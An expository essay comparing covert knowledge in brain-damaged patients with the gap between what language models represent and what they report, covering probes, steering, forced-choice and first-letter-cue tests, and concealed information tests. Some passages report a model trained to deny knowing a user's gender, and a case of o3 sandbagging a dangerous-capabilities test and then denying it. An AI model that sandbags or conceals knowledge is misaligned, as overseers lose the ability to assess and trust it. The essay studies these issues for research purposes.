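# Covert Knowledge in Neurological Patients and Methods for Finding Out What AI Models Know

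## Knowledge that is present but not reported

Covert knowledge is information that measurably affects a person's responses or internal states but that the person does not report. Psychologists and neurologists have studied it for about half a century, mostly in patients with brain damage. More recently, researchers studying AI language models have met a similar problem, because a model's answers do not always match the information inside it.

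In an early and much-cited study, *Autonomic recognition of names and faces in prosopagnosia*, Bauer (1984) tested a patient with prosopagnosia, the loss of the ability to recognise faces. The patient was shown familiar faces while an experimenter read out several names, only one of them correct. The patient did not recognise the faces, yet skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating, tended to peak at the correct name. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give advice that consistently fits a female user but to deny, when asked, having any information about the user's gender. The two cases look alike from outside, but one important difference is that the researchers trained the denial into the model, whereas nobody taught the patient to say that the faces were unfamiliar.

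### The clinical conditions

*Knowledge without awareness* (Tranel and Damasio, 1985) describes people with prosopagnosia, who cannot recognise familiar people by sight but still recognise them through other senses, such as hearing. Blindsight follows damage to the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Patients say they see nothing in part of the visual field, but they can often guess correctly where a light appeared there. Patients with spatial neglect, which usually follows damage to the right half of the brain, fail to notice things on their left although their eyes work. Amnesic patients perceive and reason normally but cannot remember recent experiences, though some of those experiences still influence what they do later.

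In split-brain patients, surgeons have cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, usually to treat severe epilepsy. A word shown on the left of the patient's view reaches only the right half, which in most people cannot speak. The patient may then say there was no word, but use the left hand to pick out the object the word named. Finally, some people with severe brain injuries make no visible response to any command. They may understand but be unable to move, or they may not understand at all.

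### Implicit and explicit knowledge

Schacter (1992), in *Implicit knowledge*, used one distinction to describe findings from several of these conditions. Explicit knowledge is what people express as conscious experience and are aware of having, as in the everyday senses of "seeing" and "remembering". People express implicit knowledge in how they perform a task, without being aware of having it and often without intending to. Augusto (2011), in *Unconscious knowledge*, describes the difference as one between availability and access. A blindsight patient who correctly guesses that there is a cross on the screen has that information available, but cannot form the further thought "I see a cross on the screen".

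Both definitions rest on awareness, which no examiner can observe directly. Schacter describes the long dispute this has caused over whether to measure awareness by what people say they noticed or by whether they can pick the right alternative when forced to choose. The evidence for perception without awareness is strong if one accepts people's own statements, but weak or nonexistent if one insists on forced choice. Researchers have also been inconsistent across conditions. In work on blindsight, guessing above chance counts as evidence of implicit knowledge, while some studies of prosopagnosia take guessing at chance as evidence that conscious recognition is absent.

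Defining covert knowledge in terms of report avoids part of this dispute. A report is what a subject says or otherwise deliberately communicates when asked directly. If a patient says they see nothing and then guesses correctly, the statement is their report, and the guess is further evidence about what information they have, whatever they experienced.

Defined this way, the term also applies to language models. The comparison between patients and models concerns measurement and does not assume that models are conscious. A model must, however, have a representation, which is an internal state that carries information about something and that later processing can use. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, defends a similar idea under the name of tacit knowledge, which she takes from the philosopher Martin Davies. Tacit knowledge consists of rules that are not written out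 anywhere in the system but describe internal structures that cause its behaviour. Behaviour that fits a rule is not enough to show tacit knowledge of it. Budding imagines a network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. Its answers may fit a rule about ears and a rule about pupils equally well, so its successes alone do not show which rule, if either, describes the structures that cause them. She grants that calling such structures "knowledge" is controversial, since many philosophers reserve the word for justified true belief.

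### How a language model produces an answer

A language model predicts text one token at a time. Tokens are words or fragments of words, and software splits the input into them before the model processes it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model then looks up a vector for each token, which is a long list of numbers learned in training that roughly represents the token's possible meanings.

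These vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came before it. A second component, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then transforms each vector separately. Both components add their results to what was already there. If *h*ₗ stands for the vectors after layer *l*, then leaving out some rescaling,

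*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + (output of attention) + (output of the MLP).

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this running total the residual stream. The numbers in it, and the others the network computes along the way, are the model's activations. Activations change with each input, while the model's weights, which are learned in training, stay the same. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", a trained model gives "Paris" a very high probability. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

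In this design, each position can draw on earlier positions but not on later ones. Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread* that this matters when a question comes after the text it concerns. Whatever the model has worked out about that text can then affect the answer only by way of later positions. A model may therefore represent something correctly while it reads the text and still fail to use it in the answer.

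A linear probe is a way to look for such a representation. To find out whether a model distinguishes true statements from false ones, a researcher runs many labelled statements through it, records the activations *h* at one layer, and fits a set of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w·h + b* is high for true statements and low for false ones. The researcher then checks whether the score also separates statements that were not used in the fitting. Keller and Eisenmann describe a study in which Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler did this with Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and after some processing of the activations at layer 12 told truths from lies with 94% accuracy. Neuroscientists had used essentially the same technique on brain scans for years, with much less detailed data. A typical scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons at each point, while a researcher can read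 every activation in a model exactly.

A successful probe shows that information is present in a form that is easy to read, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues note that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and that a probe may detect something merely correlated with the property of interest.

Steering goes a step further by intervening in the model. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the usual method. The researcher averages the activations for two contrasting groups of examples and takes the difference between the averages as a direction *d*. The researcher then adds a multiple of *d* to the activations during a new input, replacing *h* with *h + αd*, and leaves the weights unchanged. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers have found such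 directions for truthfulness, refusal and sentiment, among other things. If the answers change as expected, later layers are at least sensitive to that direction. A weak effect is harder to interpret because, as Laubrock explains, the effect depends on the angle between the direction and the boundary at which the model's answer switches, so steering along a real representation may hardly change the answer.

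### Four reasons for a missing report

*Brain potentials reflect residual face processing in a case of prosopagnosia* (Bobes, Lopera and colleagues, 2004) describes a man known as FE, who came out of a two-week coma unable to recognise his wife and children by their faces, though he knew their voices. Years later he recognised only one of 50 family photographs. At least four different states could explain why someone in his position says "I don't know who that is", or why a model gives no answer or a wrong one.

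The subject may lack the information. Not every patient with prosopagnosia shows covert recognition, and a model cannot know about a private event that was never in its training data or prompt. But a negative test is weak evidence that the information is missing. FE showed no sign of covert recognition on one behavioural task that looked for effects of meaning across faces and names, yet his skin responses were larger for familiar faces than for unfamiliar ones. Barez and colleagues likewise warn against concluding from a probe's low accuracy that a model does not encode a property.

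The subject may also have the information but be unable to put it into speech. The split brain is the clearest anatomical example. For the other conditions, Schacter and his co-workers suggested in 1988 that a common system underlies conscious experience, and that damage can disconnect it from the parts of the brain that process faces, words or places. This would explain why patients lose awareness in one domain and keep it in the rest, but Schacter himself acknowledged that there is little independent evidence for such a system. Another explanation, which doesn't require a disconnection, is that a damaged face-recognition system may still work well enough to influence other tasks but not well enough to produce a name. Schacter thought this might explain prosopagnosia, where the remaining knowledge is usually below normal, better than amnesia, where some forms of implicit memory are fully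 intact.

Something similar happens in models, where experimenters can examine both the internal representation and the answer. Laubrock tested whether models could judge the truth of statements with and without negation, such as "Lyon is not in Spain". Probes decoded the truth with perfect or near-perfect accuracy in every model, but several base models did not use it in their answers. (A base model has learned to predict text but has not had the further training, called post-training, that turns it into an assistant.) Post-training corrected the answers. Since the truth was already decodable in the base models, they lacked a working route from the representation to the answer.

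Another subject may have weak evidence and a cautious response criterion, which is the strength of evidence that someone requires before saying "yes". Signal detection theory separates this criterion from sensitivity, the ability to tell two kinds of stimulus apart. Let *H* be the proportion of familiar faces that a person calls familiar and *F* the proportion of unfamiliar faces that the person also calls familiar, and let *z* convert a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. Then

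sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and criterion *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

In *Neurofunctional Signature of Hyperfamiliarity for Unknown Faces*, the patient GN called 16 of 18 familiar faces familiar, but also 6 of 18 unfamiliar ones. Her sensitivity was 1.65, against about 3.8 for healthy people of her age, and her criterion was −0.39, which means that she said "familiar" too readily. By the same formulas, a person with GN's sensitivity but a very cautious criterion of +2 would call about 12% of familiar faces familiar and almost none of the unfamiliar ones. On a simple recognition test, this result would look much like prosopagnosia, even though the person could tell the faces apart as well as GN. Critics have similarly explained blindsight as cautious answers based on faint but conscious vision, though Schacter judged that this explanation does not easily account for some of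 the evidence.

Laubrock's pilot test of four commercial models shows that a strict criterion can hide a model's knowledge, but cannot explain every poor result. The models judged whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. None of them called more than 16% of the AI messages AI, and the two models that had written those messages recognised at most 7% and 14% of their own. Yet the confidence ratings of one of the two, Claude Opus 4.6, would rank a random AI message as more likely to be AI than a random human one 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt, where guessing gives 50%. It could tell the messages apart fairly well but needed strong evidence before answering "AI". For the smallest model, GPT-5.4-mini, the figure was 20% to 34%, clearly worse than guessing. A strict criterion cannot explain this, because it applies to every message alike and doesn't change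 how they rank. Laubrock infers that in such cases the evidence behind the judgment puts the messages in the wrong order.

Finally, the subject may know something and not report it. Schacter rejects the tempting suspicion that the patients are deceiving their examiners, because laboratories routinely observe these dissociations and healthy people show them too. The suspicion is better supported for models. Cywiński and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's model o3 strategically underperformed on a fictional test of dangerous abilities and then denied having done so. Such deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging. It is one form of concealment, which means giving a wrong answer or none while knowing the right one.

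Failing to report knowledge is dishonest only when it is concealment. A patient whose knowledge cannot reach speech answers sincerely, and so does one who waits for stronger evidence than most people would. Laubrock describes a gap between what a model represents and what it answers as a central concern for assessing honesty. Such a gap seems a good reason to investigate, but it does not by itself show whether the model is being dishonest. The base models that made errors with negation show no sign of withholding anything.

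The hard cases are models that have learned to deny something. In a separate experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 labelled examples to a model's training data. The model's judgments of authorship shifted toward the labels, while the results of probes on the text itself changed little. Training can therefore alter what a model says without removing what it represents. The model that denies knowing the user's gender could be described the same way, without assuming that it intends to hide anything. The word "concealment" has some support in that case because the model can still be led to put the information into words. Cywiński and colleagues had most success when they wrote the opening of the model's reply and let it continue.

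Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows, including where people cannot check the answer. A solution would have to bring out what the model represents, even when a human examiner would find another answer more convincing. Researchers studying patients have mostly not faced this difficulty, because they already know the correct answer, such as whose face is in a photograph.

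## Forced choice: blindsight and recognition without recall

In a forced-choice test, the examiner offers the right answer together with one or more wrong ones, and the subject must pick one. The subject cannot answer "I don't know", so someone who insists on having seen nothing has to guess. With two options, a subject who guesses on 100 trials will get about 50 right, and will get 65 or more right only about twice in a thousand such tests. A score well above chance therefore means that information about the stimulus is influencing the response, even if the subject denies having any. Forced choice is still a direct test, since the examiner asks about the stimulus itself. It removes only the subject's freedom to decide whether the evidence is good enough to give an answer.

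### DB and GY

Researchers who studied vision in monkeys already relied on forced choice, because a monkey cannot describe what it sees. In The Psychologist, the neuropsychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz recalled how he came to use the method on DB, a patient with damage to the right primary visual cortex who said he saw nothing on his left. Michael Sanders, an eye surgeon, had noticed that when he held out his hand, DB could find it more accurately than one might have expected. Sanders told his colleague Elizabeth Warrington, who brought in Weiskrantz because she knew of his interest in the animal research.

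According to Scientific American, the team asked DB to guess which of two options, such as two colours or two locations, applied to a target he said he could not see. He was right much more often than expected by chance, which astonished him because he had thought his guesses were random. The first results appeared in 1974. DB could tell apart lines of different orientations, and X's from O's, according to the philosopher Ian Phillips's critical review of the field, *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021).

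DB later took a two-interval test, in which a stimulus appeared during one of two periods and he had to say which. Scientific American's *Blindsight* reports that he scored 87% when the stimulus fell in his blind field and 50%, which is chance, when it fell in his sighted field. DB might have approached the task differently when he expected to see nothing, so the experimenters also ran 100 presentations that switched sides at random. He still scored 84% in the blind field. The study behind these figures, *Can blindsight be superior to 'sighted-sight'?* (2007), found no significant difference between DB's sighted field and the vision of six people his age, so poor sight on his good side does not explain the result. DB detected this kind of stimulus better in his blind field, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that blindsight is ordinary vision made uniformly dimmer.

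The most thoroughly studied patient is GY. A traffic accident when he was eight destroyed nearly all of the primary visual cortex in his left hemisphere, and he says he lost all vision to his right. In 1997 Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz flashed a small black circle three times during one of two 600-millisecond intervals, with 100 trials at each location. They tracked GY's eyes to make sure the circle stayed out of the parts of his visual field that still worked. He beat chance at choosing the correct interval at 8 of 15 locations. When he knew in advance where the circle would appear, he also improved at three more, and with a brighter display he beat chance at all but two locations.

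At two of the locations that GY knew about, 9 and 12 degrees from the centre of his gaze, he picked the correct interval on 98% and 97% of trials. But he also reported some awareness on 65% and 62% of trials there, and told the experimenters that he was "seeing a lot", so the near-perfect scores are not evidence of perception without awareness. They also raise the question of what GY means when he says, on other trials and at other locations, that he was aware of nothing.

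### How a cautious observer can look blind

Signal detection theory shows how someone can deny nearly every stimulus and still do very well at forced choice. Suppose each interval produces some amount of evidence inside the observer. Because the visual system is noisy, this amount varies with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0 when there is no stimulus and 2 when there is one. The distance between the two averages is the sensitivity, so *d′* = 2.

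Now suppose the observer is asked after a single interval whether there was a stimulus, and says "yes" only if the evidence is above 3. The evidence from a stimulus exceeds 3, which is one standard deviation above its average, only 16% of the time, so the observer denies about five stimuli out of six. Noise alone exceeds 3 about once in 740 intervals. If half of the intervals contain a stimulus, the observer answers correctly only 58% of the time, which an examiner could easily mistake for guessing.

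Next, give the same observer two intervals and ask which one held the stimulus. They no longer need a criterion and can just pick the interval with more evidence. The difference between the two amounts averages 2 and has a standard deviation of √2, since the noise in both intervals contributes to it. The stimulus therefore wins with a probability of Φ(2/√2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal curve that lies below *x*. This comes to 92%. In general, for a criterion *k* standard deviations above the average of the noise,

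share of stimuli reported = 1 − Φ(*k* − *d′*), and share of correct two-interval choices = Φ(*d′*/√2).

With the criterion fixed at 3, the two scores rise together as sensitivity grows, but at very different levels:

| Sensitivity *d′* | Stimuli reported | Correct interval chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 64% |
| 1 | 2% | 76% |
| 2 | 16% | 92% |
| 3 | 50% | 98% |

The last row is not far from GY's results at the locations he knew about. But the theory does not describe what any of these observers experience. The one who reports 16% of stimuli may have a faint impression on most of the other trials and not think it worth calling "seeing", or may have no impression on those trials while the evidence still guides the choice. Both would produce the same numbers, so high forced-choice scores together with denials of seeing do not settle what blindsight is.

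### The case for degraded conscious vision

Phillips argues that blindsight patients consciously see the stimuli they respond to. He thinks their experience is faint and different in kind from normal sight, so they hesitate to call it seeing. Campion, Latto and Smith made a similar argument in 1983, but most researchers thought later evidence had refuted it.

Some of this later evidence supports Phillips. In 1998, Azzopardi and Cowey measured GY's criterion and found a value of about 2 in yes-no detection and about 0 in two-interval choices. On their scale, where zero is midway between the two averages, the observer in the example above also has a criterion of 2. For moving targets, GY's sensitivity was the same in both tasks, so a difference in criterion was enough to explain why he denied that targets were present when he could detect them.

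The wording of the instruction also matters. Stoerig and Barth flashed a bright white patch at many points in GY's blind field and told him to press a button "when you see something". He hardly ever pressed it, except for a few points near the centre of his gaze, where some of his cortex had survived. When they changed the instruction to "when you are aware of something", he responded across large parts of the field. Weiskrantz had described a similar patient, EY, in 1980. Instructions should shift a patient's criterion for responding in this way, but a patient with no experience at all should have nothing to report under either wording.

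Phillips also offers another explanation for a result that looks like strong evidence for unconscious vision. Persaud and Cowey asked GY to say in which of two quadrants a striped patch had *not* appeared. When the patch was clearly visible to a normal eye but fell in his blind field, he wrongly chose its actual location 62% of the time, compared with 64% when they asked him where it was. They reasoned that if the information had been conscious, he would have used it to avoid the patch. But GY may have followed a natural rule: answer as usual unless you see the patch, and only then pick the other quadrant. Since he counts so little as seen, he would almost always answer as usual and choose the patch. Phillips adds that supporters of unconscious vision also face the puzzle of why information that can guide a slow, deliberate choice could not guide the opposite choice.

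Defenders of blindsight often point out that patients can perform equally well in both halves of their visual field and still report awareness in only one. Phillips thinks this proves little, because equal scores can come from different abilities. A colour-blind driver may know that a traffic light means stop from its position, while someone who cannot perceive shapes may know it from its colour. They answer equally well, but their experiences of the light differ, and such differences may also lead people to apply different standards when reporting what they saw.

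### Static targets and an unstable criterion

Azzopardi and Cowey's results for static targets are harder to explain by caution alone. Signal detection theory predicts that a person's sensitivity in the two-interval task should be √2 times their yes-no sensitivity, *d′*. The evidence from the first interval minus the evidence from the second averages *d′* if the stimulus comes first and −*d′* if it comes second. These averages are 2*d′* apart, and the difference has a standard deviation of √2, so two-interval sensitivity should be 2*d′*/√2, or √2*d′*. This rule held for healthy people, but for static targets in his blind field, GY's two-interval sensitivity was higher than the rule predicted from his yes-no sensitivity. A shift in criterion cannot produce such a gap, because *d′* already allows for the criterion.

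In *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, Yoshida and Isa (2015) found the same pattern in two macaques with damage to the primary visual cortex on one side. The animals used eye movements to respond to identical stimuli in a forced-choice task and a yes-no task. In the affected field, their sensitivity was significantly higher in the forced-choice task. The normal field showed no such gap, even for stimuli near the limit of vision. According to the review *The nature of blindsight*, the usual inference from such results is that some information is available for discrimination but not for detection, and that this information is not conscious.

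Phillips prefers an explanation that Azzopardi and Cowey themselves suggested in 2001. The calculation of *d′* assumes that the criterion stays in one place. If it wanders from trial to trial with a standard deviation of *s*, the effect is the same as adding noise to the evidence, and the measured yes-no sensitivity falls to

*d′*/√(1 + *s*²).

An observer with a true *d′* of 2 whose criterion varies by one standard deviation would appear to have a *d′* of only 1.4. Two-interval choices need no criterion, so they would be unaffected. Azzopardi and Cowey found some support for a shifting criterion in the way GY's answers depended on his immediately preceding ones. Phillips also warns against relying heavily on the √2 rule, since other researchers have found that it sometimes fails in people with normal sight.

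### The reply: awareness is lower than sensitivity predicts

Michel and Lau (2021), in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that some patients are aware of some stimuli, especially fast-moving, high-contrast ones. They base their argument on the static or slow, low-contrast targets for which the patient GY most clearly denies awareness. They argue that even if GY has some experience of these targets, it could explain his performance only if it were an experience of the feature he is judging. A vague sense that something happened cannot explain how a patient tells a horizontal line from a vertical one.

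They explain the effect of wording the same way. Patients may have learned to tell from signs such as their own eye movements that a stimulus has appeared, without consciously seeing what it is. Such patients would say they were "aware" of something but deny that they "saw" it. In a study by Mazzi and colleagues that Phillips cites in support of his view, the patient reported awareness more than half the time but scored at chance on four of the five tasks. DB sometimes did better when the experimenters arranged conditions so that he reported no experience at all. Neither result fits well with Phillips's prediction that reports of awareness and performance should rise and fall together when the criterion is fixed.

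Their best evidence is a 2011 experiment by Persaud and colleagues. The experimenters showed GY weaker stimuli in his good field so that he was equally accurate in both fields. He still reported awareness on 43% of trials in the good field and 3% in the blind one. If the stimuli were equally detectable in both fields, his criterion for reporting awareness must have been about 1.7 standard deviations higher in the blind field. Michel and Lau find such a large difference implausible, because people with normal sight have trouble using different criteria for different places and are slow to change them. GY was also as willing to bet money on his answers in the blind field as in the good one, so general caution or fear of losing does not explain the gap in reported awareness. But his high bets were a poorer guide to which answers were correct in the blind field, so he seemed to know that he did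 well there overall without being able to tell on which trials.

Equal accuracy in telling stimuli apart does not guarantee that they are equally detectable, as Michel and Lau acknowledge. They suggest that detection may be what blindsight impairs, and they cite the results for static targets as evidence. In their view, appealing to an unstable criterion still leaves the question of why it is unstable for static targets and not for moving ones. Their explanation is that GY had no experience of the static targets to anchor his criterion. Phillips attributes the instability to a lack of stored traces from earlier experience. This could explain the difference if GY makes more use of motion in everyday life, but Michel and Lau say there is no evidence that he does.

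Phillips disagrees most deeply with Michel and Lau about what a criterion is. Phillips treats it as part of how a person decides what to answer. Michel and Lau propose that there is also a perceptual criterion, a level that activity in the visual system must reach before it produces any experience. They note that neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is present, without causing anyone to hallucinate one.

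The earlier example shows how this could lead to blindsight. An observer with a *d′* of 2 and a neutral criterion at 1 reports 84% of stimuli. If brain damage shrinks all of the activity, both signal and noise, to a third, sensitivity is still 2 because the averages and the spread have shrunk together. But if the criterion stays at 1, it is now three of the new standard deviations above the average of the noise, and the observer reports 16% of stimuli. These are the same figures as before, but here the reports have fallen because the visual signals have weakened and the criterion has not adjusted, rather than because the observer has become more cautious.

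Phillips had already given two reasons in his own paper for not positing a perceptual criterion. First, his account needs only a weak signal and a response criterion, whereas the alternative adds another process. Second, patients report more when the instructions, the available answers or their motivation change, as one would expect if the criterion belongs to the response. He grants that the first reason would lose its force if there were independent grounds for believing in perceptual criteria, and Michel and Lau offer some. In one experiment they cite, researchers altered the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of mice on unpredictable trials. This shifted the animals' criterion with little effect on sensitivity, and did so too quickly for the mice to have changed strategy. Such findings make perceptual criteria more credible in general, but they do not show that one explains GY's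 reports.

Michel argues in *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* that examiners can miss unconscious perception by asking about the wrong feature. In a 2015 experiment by Peters and Lau, healthy people judged the tilt of a striped patch in each of two intervals, then bet on whichever judgment they trusted more. Unknown to them, some intervals held no patch. Someone who perceived the tilt unconsciously should have judged it correctly but bet at random. But people who could judge the tilt also tended to bet on the interval with the patch, and sceptics took this as evidence against unconscious perception. Michel objects that a glimpse of something greyish is enough to win the bet, while the judgment requires seeing the tilt. People may have seen a blur consciously while perceiving its tilt only unconsciously. He calls the mistake the criterion content fallacy. To avoid it, an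 examiner must ask people to report the same feature that the other task requires them to judge.

A cautious criterion seems enough to explain GY's denials for moving targets. For static targets, the explanation also requires his criterion to be unstable, for reasons still disputed, and the difference between 43% and 3% remains awkward for Phillips. On either view GY has covert knowledge, and the dispute is about why he doesn't report it. If Phillips is right, GY could report more by lowering his standards, but if Michel and Lau are right, doing so would let him say "yes" more often without giving him anything more to describe.

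### Words that models recognise but do not produce

Similarly, people may be unable to recall a word when asked an open question, yet recognize it among several options. Someone with a word on the tip of the tongue can often guess its first letter and would know the word at once on seeing it. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for something comparable in six language models, four sizes of Qwen2.5 and two of Llama-3.1. All six were released in 2024 and are well behind the best current models.

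The test set had 1,503 English and 903 Chinese words, each with a definition. The researchers left out proper names and definitions that gave away part of the answer, and had a model paraphrase the remaining definitions so that none matched a dictionary entry word for word. Each model had 21 attempts to name each word. On the first, it always took the most probable next token, and on the other 20 it sampled tokens according to their probabilities. A word counted as a failure only if no attempt produced an acceptable answer. The models failed on 15% to 29% of the English words and 57% to 72% of the Chinese ones, which the researchers had chosen to be harder. A failure does not prove that the model could never produce the word, since a word with a 10% chance on each sampled attempt would still be missing from all 20 of them 12% of the time.

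For each failure, the model then had to choose the word from four options. The options were shown in four different orders, so that a preference for one position would give only one correct answer in four. Xia and colleagues counted a word as recognised if the model chose it in at least three of the orders, and as unrecognised if it chose it in at most one. If every choice were an independent guess, there would be about one recognised word for every fifteen unrecognised ones. Instead, recognised words outnumbered unrecognised ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese.

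Apart from luck, a model may be able to pick the right answer in multiple choice by working out which option best fits the definition, even if it would never have thought of the word. To test how much this matters, the researchers replaced the right answer with a decoy, a real word that nearly fit the definition. The models chose the decoy in 28% to 41% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. When the right answer was back among the options, they chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy. Fit to the definition therefore explains part of the models' success, and probably more than the decoy results suggest, because the right answer fits better than the decoy.

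Harder tests lowered the ratios. They fell to 5.7 to 1 and 3.2 to 1 when the definitions of the wrong options overlapped as much as possible with that of the right one. Every model also had to define each word when it saw it, and a judge model marked the definitions from four of them. When only words that passed both tests counted as recognised, the ratios for these four models fell from 10.0 to 3.9 in English and from 4.3 to 1.7 in Chinese. The strictest count treated a word as unrecognised if the model failed either test or gave an ambiguous result. On that count, the ratio was 1.7 to 1 in English and 0.65 to 1 in Chinese. The number of words a model "knows but cannot name" therefore depends a good deal on how the examiner defines recognition, particularly in Chinese.

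### A first letter as a cue

Xia and colleagues therefore relied most on a test without options. After a model failed on a word, they gave it the first letter, or the first character in Chinese, and asked again 20 times. They also asked another 20 times without the cue, because further attempts sometimes succeed without help. This matched retry recovered 11.2% of the English words and 4.5% of the Chinese ones. The correct cue raised recovery to 61.6% and 34.3%, gains of 50.3 and 29.8 percentage points over the retry. A wrong first letter or character lowered it to 4.8% and 1.3%, below the retry rates, so not just any hint helped.

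One English item shows the effect unusually clearly. Its definition described the belief that a country should manage its foreign relations without input from others. The largest Qwen model answered "isolationism" all 21 times, although it always picked "unilateralism" when that was one of the four options. When told that the word began with *u*, it answered "unilateralism" in all 20 samples. It never gave that answer without the letter or with a wrong one.

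Improvement with a first-letter cue is stronger evidence than success at multiple choice because the model has to supply more of the answer. A multiple-choice question contains the whole answer, which the model need only compare with three others, whereas a first letter leaves many possible words and the model must produce the rest of the right one. The comparison also uses the same words with and without the cue, so the gain cannot come from one group of words being easier than another, as it might when a researcher compares recognised words with unrecognised ones.

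An example shows how such a small hint could matter so much. Suppose a model gives "isolationism" a 97% chance and "unilateralism" 2%. "Unilateralism" would then be missing from all 20 samples about two times in three. The letter *u* rules out "isolationism", and "unilateralism" may now be the strongest candidate left. In that case, the knowledge was present before the hint but ranked below a competitor. Caution does not explain the missing answer, as it does in blindsight as Phillips describes it, where patients hold back an answer they could give.

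The cue might instead start a search, in which the model looks for any word that begins with *u* and fits the definition, even if "unilateralism" was not already among its candidates. To examine this possibility, Xia and colleagues gave the same kind of cue for other targets. Given the first letter of an invented word, the models produced that word in none of 1,600 English cases and one of 1,596 Chinese cases. Given the first letter of a decoy, they produced the decoy on 14% to 21% of English items, but given the first letter of the true answer, they produced the true answer on 53% to 73% of the same items. When both were scored the same way, the models produced the true answer 2.0 to 2.9 times as often as the decoy in English and 1.6 to 2.0 times as often in Chinese.

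These controls show that the cue reaches real words stored in the model. They do not rule out that the model searches for a fitting word after the cue arrives, since a search would also pass over invented words and prefer the answer that fits better. When English decoys fitted the definition as well as the answers did, the model still produced the answer on 28.9 percentage points more of the items, which is harder to explain as a search. But this estimate comes from only 44 items, and there was no such difference in Chinese. The researchers acknowledge that settling the matter would take evidence that the model already represented the word before the cue arrived.

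Ambiguous definitions do not explain the gain. Three people checked the English failures by hand, and for 330 of 640, at least two of them agreed that only one answer was correct. The cue added 50.5 points on these, almost the same as overall. The effect does seem specific to words. When the researchers repeated the test on 300 facts of other kinds, the cue recovered only 2%. The cue also recovered some of the words that the models had failed to recognise, though fewer of them, so failing a multiple-choice test does not prove that the word is missing.

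### What the models said about their failures

Xia and colleagues also let the models report the state themselves. A model could answer with the word, say that it had the word on the tip of its tongue, or say that it did not know. If these reports were informative, "tip of the tongue" should have been more common for words the model could recognise than for words it could not. They measured this with an odds ratio, which is 1 when "tip of the tongue" is equally likely for both kinds of word. They asked right after telling the model that its answer was wrong, because in a new conversation its report may be about some other word. The odds ratio was 1.06, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.50. In new conversations, it was 0.90.

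How often a model claimed to have a word on the tip of its tongue depended mostly on its family. In a wider comparison of fourteen models on the English words, Gemma-3-27B made 4 such reports and Mistral-7B made 1,468, although the number of words each model failed to name but recognised differed by no more than a factor of four. The way of asking also made a large difference. The larger Llama model made only 10 such reports in new conversations, but when asked right after a failure, it made them for 78% of the words it could recognise. The extra reports were no better a guide to which words it knew. The odds ratio allows for how often a model makes the report, so a strict or lax criterion cannot explain this result, though it might explain a patient's denials.

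Before trying, a model rated from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it could pick out the word. These ratings did no better than chance at predicting whether it would fail to name the word. A probe on the model's activations did somewhat better, as did the probability the model gave to the token "Yes" when asked the same thing as a yes-no question. Neither of these two measures reliably distinguished words the model would recognise from words it would not. The failure rate of the other five models on the same word was a better predictor of failure than any of the probes. The probes may therefore have detected little more than which words are hard, so their success does not show self-knowledge.

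## Tests for knowledge that is being hidden

Forced choice works only if the subject tries to pick the right answer. A thief who knows what was stolen can point to something else, and a model can choose wrong answers on a test of dangerous abilities. An examiner who saw only the answers could not tell either of them from a subject who knows nothing.

Forensic psychologists have two ways to detect knowledge that someone is hiding. In a concealed information test, the examiner disregards the answers and measures a bodily response that is hard to control. In symptom validity testing, the examiner looks for a score so low that guessing cannot explain it. Researchers have recently tried both methods on language models. Decades earlier, researchers used the concealed information test to look for knowledge that a patient did not know he had.

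### The concealed information test

Suppose a thief took a necklace and the police have kept this out of the news. An examiner asks a suspect what the thief took, reads out five possibilities (a watch, a camera, a necklace, a laptop and a coin collection) and records a response such as skin conductance after each. All five are equally plausible to someone who doesn't know what was stolen, so the necklace should produce the largest response about one time in five. Someone who knows it was the necklace will tend to respond more strongly to it than to the other items, whatever they say aloud.

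One question provides only weak evidence, so the examiner asks about other details in the same way. If an innocent suspect were asked ten questions with five items each, the true item would produce the largest response on six or more questions in only about 6 tests out of 1,000. This assumes that the true items are no more striking than the decoys and that the suspect has not heard about the true items elsewhere.

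A strong response shows recognition, but it does not prove guilt or lying. A witness to the theft might respond as strongly as the thief. The psychologist David Lykken described the method in 1959, and *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapted it for AI.

### Skin responses in prosopagnosia

The test requires neither an admission nor an intent to deceive, so Bauer could use it in *Autonomic recognition of names and faces in prosopagnosia*. The experimenter showed a patient known as LF the faces of celebrities and of his own family, and read out five names for each. When LF chose among the names himself, he did no better than chance, but his skin responses indicated the correct one far more accurately.

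Ellis and Lewis (2001), in *Capgras delusion*, explain how researchers measure skin conductance responses to faces. They apply a voltage, typically a little over one volt, through two electrodes on the fingers of one hand and measure the current to find how well the skin conducts. Arousal makes sweat rise in its ducts, which increases conductance even if the person is not visibly sweating. The response peaks between one and five seconds after a face appears, and the peak is considerably larger for a familiar face.

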